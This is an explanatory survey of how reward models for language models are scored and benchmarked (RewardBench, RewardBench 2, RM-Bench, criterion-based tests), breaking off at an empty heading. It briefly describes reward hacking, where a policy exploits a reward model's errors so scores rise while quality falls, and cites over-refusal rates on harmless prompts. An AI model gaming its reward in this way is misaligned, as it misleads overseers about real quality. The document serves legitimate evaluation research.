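# Testing reward models for adjustability to users and for trustworthy uncertainty

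## Reward models and how they are usually tested

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, or picks the better of two answers, in place of a human judge. Developers of language models need reward models because training requires far more judgements than people can supply, and because much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down as a rule. They collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use it to make the remaining judgements. Most tests of reward models check only whether the better of two answers gets the higher score. These tests give little information about whether the model's judgement changes correctly from one user to another, or whether its confidence can be trusted.

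### What a reward model is for

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind most chatbots. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as two steps. Developers first train a reward model on human preferences or use a publicly available one. Then they train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to get high scores from the reward model. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this second step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy a little at a time to make high-scoring answers more probable. The goal is to maximize the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

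The process can omit human labels altogether. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, takes its prompts from a well-known set of human preference data but ignores the preferences and gets every reward from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model.

Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, say sixteen, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

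The reward model's mistakes become the system's mistakes, and optimizing strongly for high scores makes this worse because it favors outputs that the reward model overrates. The result, called over-optimization or reward hacking, is that the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually say which of two answers they prefer. They do not hand out scores, so a formula has to turn their choices into numbers. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it from the assumption that every item has some hidden strength, and that A beats B with probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to its score r, this becomes

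P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

If answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that A will win with probability sigmoid(1), or about 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot fix the level of the scores. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the level may even differ from prompt to prompt, so a poem with a score of 7 need not be better than a proof with a score of 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

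Multiplying the scores does change the prediction. Doubling them from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted probability that A beats B from 73% to 88%, although A still ranks above B.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair (a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer), the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B, so the second case changes the model much more.

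### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) sorts reward models into three types, according to where the score comes from.

A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. The survey calls this type "discriminative", and other papers call it a "sequence classifier".

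A generative reward model, also commonly called an LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that writes its judgment as text. The developer gives it a prompt, usually two answers, and instructions on how to judge them, and the model names the better answer.

An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit model scores an answer by how much training has raised the answer's probability. The score is β ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)), where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the policy it started from, and β is a constant.

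Scalar and implicit reward models can perform differently even though they share a formula. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, apparently because they rely more on particular words than on meaning. But they did as well as the scalar models or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

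The evidence on generative models conflicts. Lambert writes that they tend to score lower than other reward models on tests of reward models. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on long research reports, where the best generative model averaged 79% and the best scalar model 64%. But size may explain a good part of that lead, since most of the generative models were far larger than the scalar ones and the only small one scored 36%.

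### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy

Reward models are usually tested on preference pairs held out from training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and guessing gives 50%. Razin, Lin and colleagues count tied scores as half a success, while *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts them as a failure and calls the measure the "win rate".

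Best-of-N accuracy is stricter, because the right answer has to score higher than every other answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The two measures can rank models differently. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two research reports 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 82%. With four reports to choose from, GPT-4.1 scored 58% and Gemini 81%. The four-report figures are rough because there were only 33 sets, but Gemini also led on 138 sets of three, with 91% to GPT-4.1's 60%. Anyone who plans to use a reward model for best-of-N selection has reason to prefer the stricter test.

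Both measures use only the order of the scores. As Razin, Wang and colleagues point out, accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A model gets the same credit for giving the chosen answer a 51% chance as for giving it 99%, and a wrong prediction lowers accuracy by the same amount at either level of confidence. Both measures also need an answer key that marks one answer to each prompt as right, regardless of who chose it.

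### Three ways to arrive at 50%

A reward model that gives two answers the same score predicts that each will win half the time. It might do so in at least three quite different situations.

A reward model may give two answers equal scores only because the prompt is unlike anything in its training data. For example, if the prompt concerns a fault in a rare marine engine, answer A could be correct and every mechanic would prefer it, but the model has learned nothing that would separate it from the other answer.

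When users ask for an explanation of a technical concept, some prefer a concise definition and others a detailed account with examples. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses this case to show that users can have different preferences without disagreeing about quality. If users divide evenly, a 50% chance of preferring the concise definition is the correct forecast for a user drawn at random, but it doesn't help predict which explanation a particular user would prefer.

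Or the answers may be equally good to everyone. For example, Malik and colleagues use the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow". If one answer is red and the other green, a rater who has to choose one has no reason to prefer either.

Pairwise accuracy is the same in all three situations. The table gives the expected accuracy, counting ties as half, and then what the best possible model could reach with each kind of help. These figures hold if all mechanics agree, each user has a settled taste in explanations, and choices between colours are random.

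| Why the prediction is 50% | Accuracy now | With many more labels from random people | With the user's taste known, but no new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompt (marine engine) | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| People disagree (short or long explanation) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Equally good answers (red or green) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Knowing the user settles which response is better only when people disagree, and more ordinary labels settle it only when the prompt is unfamiliar. For the colours of the rainbow, there is nothing to settle, so a developer who saw the 50% and looked for a better model would waste money.

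The confusion between disagreement and equal quality starts in training. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater a private set of scores and defines the pooled probability that A wins as the average of the raters' separate probabilities. If one rater's scores favour A by 3 points and another's favour B by 3, their probabilities of choosing A are 95% and 5%, which average 50%. Two indifferent raters also average 50%, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices receives the same number in both cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning information that affected the rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive. The most obvious example is the rater's identity.

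Hidden context can also cause harm when the predicted probability is far from 50%. The same three authors give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the users are well off and would rather read something else, while the other 20% are low-income students who need the information. A reward model that perfectly fits these choices gives an 80% probability that a user will prefer something else. Its pairwise accuracy is a respectable 80%, but it is wrong about every low-income student.

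Developers often discard the evidence that raters disagreed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the comparisons in recent datasets with several raters per pair end in split votes, and that the standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice. A vote of three to two then trains the model exactly as a vote of five to nothing does. If the developer keeps the vote shares, a Bradley-Terry model can match a unanimous vote with a wide gap between the two answers' scores and an even vote with no gap. Gârbacea's claim that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split is too strong in that case. But a narrow gap is the model's only way to represent disagreement, as Fang and colleagues observe, and the model also gives a narrow gap to two answers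 of nearly equal quality.

### Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and tunability

Two terms from statistics cover part of this. Epistemic uncertainty, as in the marine engine example, comes from a model's lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels, which more data of the same kind does not remove. For a model that receives only the prompt and the answers, the preference for short or long explanations and the choice between red and green are both aleatoric.

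*RewardUQ* gives a common way of separating the two, using entropy to measure uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction across all models that are plausible given the data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of their separate predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder. If two plausible models predict 99% and 1%, the average is 50% and the total is 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. If both models predict 50%, the whole bit is aleatoric. Done well, this calculation would distinguish the marine engine from the explanation and the rainbow, but it would not distinguish those two from each other.

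To tell those two apart, something has to be added to the input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that although further samples cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, measuring additional features can. The user's taste is such a feature. Disagreement between people is thus aleatoric for a reward model without a user profile and may largely vanish for one that has it, while the toss-up between red and green remains whatever the profile contains. (The terms are less settled than this makes them sound: *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds several competing definitions of each in the literature.)

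A tunable reward model, which many papers call "steerable", is one that can use such additions. Its judgement changes with a stated criterion, a user profile or a history of the user's choices. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a suitable test as one that measures whether a model can be aligned to many different attributes, with any trade-off between them. Each item is a question with several responses, and every response has a value for every attribute, so the right choice depends on which attributes the tester asks for. For the technical explanation, the prediction for the short answer should go from 50% to nearly 100% for a user who wants brevity, and to nearly zero for a user who wants detail. The model's verdict on the marine engine should not change for either user, because a taste for brevity or detail does not affect which repair is correct.

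Views differ on what a reward model should be tested against. Malik and colleagues chose to test mostly on answers that are verifiably right or wrong, because human preferences make the target subjective. Gârbacea objects to using any single target, because it fits an "average user" who may not exist. A reward model could be tested against one standard of quality for everybody, a written criterion, a particular user's choices, how often its predictions come true, or how people's judgments actually split.

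## The case for one shared standard of quality

Most tests of reward models apply one standard of quality to everybody, and there is a good case for doing so. People who disagree about how long an explanation should be all want its facts to be right, and everyone who asks for a sorting function wants it to run without crashing. A reward model that prefers broken code to working code is useless to all of them, even if it adapts well to their tastes.

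With a standard of this kind, anyone can check the labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that accuracy on the older test sets stops between 60 and 70%, because the raters disagreed with one another. A reward model that scores 65% on such a set might be nearly perfect or might have a lot of room to improve. That ceiling goes away if one answer contains a bug and the other does not. A good reward model, they write, "will choose the correct one 100% of the time", and a sceptic can check which answer is correct by running the code.

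A fixed answer key also lets developers compare models and find faults that matter regardless of the user's taste. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 reward models on the same pairs of answers. UltraRM-13b preferred the helpful answer on 95% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, but preferred a refusal on only 18% of dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite fault, preferring a refusal on 93% of the dangerous requests but the helpful answer on only 42% of the harmless ones.

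Malik and colleagues also argue on grounds of fairness that judging answers as right or wrong favours no group's preferences. This argument is convincing for mathematics but less so for safety, where somebody has to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse.

### RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB

Most later tests follow the format set by RewardBench, which scores models by pairwise accuracy on preference pairs. Its 2,985 prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the reasoning items pair correct code with a wrong version that differs by a word or two, and accuracy on the reasoning section ranged from 35% to 97%. The older preference sets, whose raters disagreed, count half as much as the other sections.

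A benchmark with a public answer key can leak into training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of Skywork-Reward, which once led the RewardBench ranking, removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

Some of the pairs were also flawed. One group sets answers by GPT-4 Turbo against answers by Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising how a strong model writes, without noticing whether the content is right. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs, with a small error in the rejected one. In one example, the correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and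 a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.18 gap between the longer wrong answer and the correct one amounts to a 54% chance that the longer answer is better. Pairwise accuracy counts this near-tie as an error like any other.

RM-Bench has each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, Skywork-Reward scored the right answer higher only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

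*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of prompts to more than 49 kinds of real use and added best-of-N lists. It reports a positive correlation between scores on the benchmark and the results of aligning language models. But a language model decided which answers were preferable, as Malik and colleagues point out, so the answer key is harder to check than a unit test.

### How RewardBench 2 is built

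RewardBench 2, built by much the same team as the first version, takes about 70% of its prompts from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from tests that developers also run on finished language models, so scores on the benchmarks and the tests can rise and fall together partly because the questions are the same. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty widely used tests to rule out overlap, and cut an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

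| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the team established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No invented or mistaken facts | Two language models had to agree; spot checks |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then a manual check |
| Math | 183 | Correct solution | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item |
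| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the rules for that kind of request require | GPT-4o with written rules, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered question; manual check of the method only |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Written and checked by hand |

Some labels are therefore more reliable than others. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter u, but judging whether an account of Test cricket is accurate depended mostly on two language models agreeing.

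Outside the Ties domain, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, which leaves a wider range of scores above random guessing than a choice between two would. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. One of the team's own reward models fell from 88.9 to 72.6. Some of the drop may come from the format. A model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same right answer appears in each comparison, but a model could lose many points even if the questions were no harder.

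The order of the models hardly changed. Across 17 reward models that the team trained, scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. (Three of the 17 were bad on purpose, which pushes the figure up.)

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in the published results, 84.1. It scored 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. This 8-billion-parameter scalar model outscored much larger general-purpose language models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), although Gemini was clearly better at mathematics.

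### How the Ties domain is scored

The Ties domain comes closest to a test of uncertainty. Its prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. A good reward model should give all the correct answers similar scores and score every wrong answer well below them.

The reward model first scores each answer separately. Two checks then use the highest and lowest scores among the right answers and the highest score among the wrong answers.

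- Accuracy: the lowest right answer must score above the highest wrong one.
- Margin: the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two. Here are three invented reward models with the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow".

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
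|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Violet | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lowest right minus highest wrong | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Highest right minus lowest right | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy check | pass | pass | fail |
| Margin check | pass | fail | fail |

Model B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But a policy trained on its scores gains 0.5 by changing its answer from pink, which is wrong, to violet, which is right, and 2.6 by changing it from violet to red, which is also right. The reward for always naming the same colour is about five times the reward for being correct. Malik and colleagues justify the margin check on the grounds that, in RLHF, the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards less variety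 among them.

Malik and colleagues describe Ties as testing whether a model is "well-calibrated between equivalently valid answers". They use "calibrated" more loosely than usual. It normally means that things given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The margin check compares one gap with another, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the result. Model A would still pass if its scores were ten times as large, even though it would then predict with more than 99% probability that a rater prefers red to violet, when the correct figure is 50%. It would also pass with scores a tenth as large, although it would then give only a 56% probability that a rater prefers violet to pink.

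Ties also covers only one reason to predict 50%, which is that the answers are equally good to everyone. The team knew which answers were equivalent when it wrote the questions. A high Ties score is therefore not evidence that a reward model's predictions would be suitably uncertain about an unfamiliar fault in a marine engine, or about an explanation that half of its users would find too long.

Within those limits, the domain does measure something that accuracy does not. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the top model, scores 96.6 on Focus and 67.4 on Ties. Yet two papers that use RewardBench 2, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), leave the domain out because it does not fit a procedure in which a judge picks one best answer out of four.

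### RewardBench 2 scores, best-of-N selection and PPO

A benchmark is more useful if its scores predict how well a reward model performs in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses of reward models and got very different results.

The team tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model picked one of the 16, and the team graded the picks. The correlation between a reward model's average grade and its RewardBench 2 score was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, which the team attributes to the seven tests not measuring any corresponding skill.

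That is strong evidence, but the 0.87 was measured with a fairly weak language model writing the answers. The team also tried better models and dropped them, because so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. A developer with a strong model could therefore expect less benefit from a higher benchmark score.

The PPO experiment had 17 training runs, each with a different reward model. All started from the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. A comparable model trained with DPO scores 60.3. The table shows five of the runs.

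| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, two sets of preference data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, one set, one pass through the data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, one set, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two sets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

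A very low benchmark score reliably predicted a bad result. The reward model that scored 6.1 made the policy much worse than it had been at the start. Among reasonable reward models, though, the score made little difference. Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained on prompts like those used in PPO had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, and all nine policies ended between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest score.

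The last row is the biggest problem for anyone who picks a reward model from a ranking. This model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 selection, but using it in PPO improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the small gain to the reward model and the policy having different starting models. The difference need not be large, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model. Reward models built on Tulu but trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse, producing policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. The same pattern appears with the first RewardBench and with RM-Bench, so it is not specific to RewardBench 2.

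For every run, the team reported the best checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, from training. This is a sensible way to find out what a reward model can achieve, but the published figure would not show whether the policy later got worse through over-optimization. A later section covers whether other studies find a closer link between accuracy and policy quality.

### Later scores and newer benchmarks

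These benchmarks are still in regular use. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) tests its models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and RMB, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses all of these except RewardBench. Top scores on RM-Bench now leave little room for improvement. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 92.8, while its predecessor scored 70.1 when the benchmark appeared. On RewardBench 2, it lists the same model at 84.1, as before. A Stanford database has results for 188 models on RewardBench 2 and does not class the benchmark as saturated.

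Newer benchmarks have tended to specialise. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for legal work, lists others for following instructions, for answers based on retrieved documents, for images and for agents that carry out tasks. It concludes that the evaluation of reward models depends heavily on the task and the field. Specialisation qualifies the idea of a single standard but doesn't abandon it, because each of these tests still uses the same answer key for every user.

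Even results from a shared benchmark are not always comparable. *RM-OPD* uses only the 633 prompts on mathematics and safety from RewardBench 2. When a judge gives the right answer and one wrong answer the same top score, Malik and colleagues award half a point, but *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* awards none. Some studies also drop Ties, so two results labelled "RewardBench 2" may measure rather different things.

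### What a single answer key leaves out

None of these benchmarks specifies a user. That hardly matters when the error is a bug or a wrong date, but it can matter for safety prompts. In one prompt from the Safety domain of RewardBench 2, a person who plans to build a homemade tattoo gun asks for a detailed guide. According to the answer key, the right response is to refuse because of the risk of infection and scarring. A parent might agree, but a professional tattooist might find the refusal useless. The benchmark marks a reward model wrong if it prefers the guide, as the tattooist might.

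Malik and colleagues knew that people disagree about safety, so they tried to include only cases where users would agree. They left out whole categories of request, including subjective matters and questions too vague to answer, because views on how a model should behave there keep changing. Such filtering is normal for this kind of test. RM-Bench, for example, drops a chat prompt if human checkers cannot confirm that one answer is correct and the other contains the planted error. Filtering makes the answer key trustworthy, but it also removes the questions on which a reward model's scores should be uncertain or should depend on whose preference counts. A benchmark without those questions cannot detect a model that has learned only the majority's view on matters where people disagree for good reasons.

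A reward model also doesn't have to report how confident it is, and it gains nothing by signalling that a prompt is beyond its ability. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) objects more generally that a fixed set of labelled pairs covers too few of the prompts a reward model will encounter in use. This makes the lack of confidence reports more serious, because developers most need a warning when a prompt is unfamiliar.

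Both RewardBench teams have been fairly open about the benchmarks' limits. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues wrote that a crucial next step was to find out whether scores correlate with usefulness in RLHF, and presented the benchmark as one of many tools for studying "whose and what values" language models contain. After their own experiments, Malik and colleagues concluded that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. They advise developers who use PPO to train their own reward model with a top-ranked model's recipe rather than download that model. Lambert, who worked on both versions, went further in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, saying that performance is very subjective because a good response depends on the user's context and goals.

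## The case for testing against stated criteria

If a good response depends on the user's context, one remedy is to give the reward model a written criterion that reflects that context, such as "prefer the answer that a beginner could follow", along with the prompt. People then decide what counts as good, and the reward model only applies their decision. A test of this ability must make the right answer depend on the criterion, because otherwise a model could get full marks without reading it.

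This view leaves room for a shared standard, since "prefer the factually correct answer" is also a criterion. Stating it may even help. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, gave their reward model a written rule that put accuracy above style and length, and tested it on RM-Bench. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model preferred the correct one in 81.5% of comparisons, while an ordinary reward model from the Skywork family did so in 52.6%. The 81.5% figure comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, who corrected an averaging error in the original figures.

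Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put the argument in mathematical form. Take the gap between the scores of two answers, and suppose that the model has to guess which criterion the user has in mind. The error in its gap is then no larger than the sum of two parts:

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Here Δ is the true gap, Δ̂ is the model's gap, c is the user's criterion and ĉ is the criterion the model infers. Suppose the user wants brevity, so the short answer should lead by 3 points. With an instruction to favour brevity, the model scores the short answer 2 points ahead. Without one, it infers that the user wants detail and scores the short answer 2 points behind. The error is 5 points, of which 1 comes from applying the right criterion badly and 4 come from inferring the wrong one. Stating the criterion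 removes the 4 points, so a test with stated criteria measures the remaining 1.

### The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets

When Pitis and colleagues began, no open dataset had preferences that depended strongly on context, so they made the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets. These contain over 20,000 items, each with a prompt, two answers and a context. The items come in pairs with the same prompt and answers, but one item's context makes answer A better and the other's makes answer B better.

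GPT-4 Turbo wrote the material. For each prompt, it had to produce two criteria that many people might hold and two good answers, each clearly better under a different criterion. It then criticised its own proposals and rejected those that failed. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers nutrition and history, answer B covers the economics of the pizza trade, and each is better under the criterion that matches it. A second version of the data replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and a model has to infer what matters from it.

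A model that ignores the context chooses the same answer in both halves of a pair, so it is right in one half and wrong in the other. Its accuracy over the whole set is therefore 50%, however well it can tell good answers from bad ones in general.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
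| UltraRM 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B reward model, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 samples) | – | 97% | 95% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the better ones already did well when given an explicit criterion. Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the items easy so that nobody would dispute the labels.

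Attaching a criterion to each item is not enough to test whether a model uses it. Preference Bench, an older dataset, includes a criterion with each item, but the better answer is usually better by any standard. Prometheus-2, a model built to judge by criteria, scored 95.0% on the dataset without the criterion and 95.1% with it.

Pitis and colleagues also tested models with a perverse criterion, which was to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed this criterion should disagree with most of the usual labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of the labels on Preference Bench, compared with 88.3% when it had no criterion. Yet the same model scored 85.0% on RPR, probably because both answers in an RPR item are good, so the model has no strong preference to overcome.

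### Scoring both directions

Item accuracy can hide how often a model adapts to the criterion. A model that ignores the criterion gets exactly one item in each pair right, so its item accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. A stricter score gives credit for a pair only if the model is right under both criteria. A model that ignores the criterion then scores 0%, while random guessing would average 25%.

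A model with 75% item accuracy on 100 pairs, or 200 items, makes 50 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different pair, 50 pairs contain a mistake and the both-directions score is 50%. If the mistakes come two to a pair, only 25 pairs contain mistakes and the score is 75%. In general, for an item accuracy *a* of at least 50%, the both-directions score lies between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. In this example, a model that scores 50% may be following the criterion in half the pairs and ignoring it in the other half. A developer would want to know about that, and item accuracy alone doesn't reveal it.

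Pitis and colleagues report accuracy on individual items and appear to count only one half of each pair. If they had counted both halves, UltraRM would have scored exactly 50% without context, but it scored 52.3%. If GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8% on scenarios holds for both halves, it got both halves right in roughly 50% to 75% of pairs.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict when its criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 medical conversations, each with a clinician's pass-or-fail criterion for the answer, and had a language model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict on only 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another.

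The problem is probably less severe than those figures suggest. An answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". The judge was also a poor one, a small model from 2024. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion but replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of cases.

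### RABench and PrincipleBench

Yu and colleagues built RABench to test reward models on written principles, such as a preference for plain language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 for the benchmark. The prompts come from RewardBench. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle, and four others (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked the answers by how well they followed it.

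An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking on which most of the four judges agreed and dropped the answers that did not fit. Two people checked each resulting ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. This left 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 preference pairs.

The main score is pairwise accuracy. Among models from the first half of 2025, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 82.5%, followed by RewardAnything-8B, the team's own reward model, at 81.9% and DeepSeek-V3 at 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.8%, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an older scalar model, scored 71.4%.

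RewardAnything-8B reads the principle, the prompt and the whole list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. Yu and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.3%, by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 ranked lists with 150 other principles. The training penalised it more for swapping two answers of very different quality than for swapping two of similar quality. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the correct evaluations, its accuracy dropped to 62.3%.

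The top results are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped to write the answer key, and RewardAnything-8B learned from labels made in much the same way. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing judging criteria, warns that judges can agree on a flawed reading of a criterion. The human check reduces that risk, but people asked to accept or reject a ranking may accept a plausible one that they would not have chosen themselves.

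RABench also lacks reversed pairs. Yu and colleagues trained and ran a version of RewardAnything-8B without any principles, and it still reached 67.4%, presumably because those of the ten models that wrote better responses also followed principles better. Only roughly 15 of the full version's 82 points therefore depend on reading the principle.

PrincipleBench, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, uses only human labels. Three annotators had marked whether each answer contained errors, repeated itself, left out key information and so on. The benchmark keeps 487 samples in which all three agreed that one answer met the principle and the other did not. A generative model that compares two answers must choose correctly in both orders. This guards against position bias, which can be large. On another benchmark, RewardAnything-8B was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.1%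 when it came second.

But the criterion itself never reverses, which is a bigger problem here than in RABench. The best principle-following model, trained by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, scored 91.6% in September 2025. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which takes no principle, scored 89.7%, a difference of about nine samples. Nobody wants an answer that is repetitive, wrong or incomplete, so a model that has learned what people generally like can choose correctly without a principle. The labels are probably the most reliable of any benchmark in this section, but they mostly reflect a shared standard of quality.

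### RMGAP

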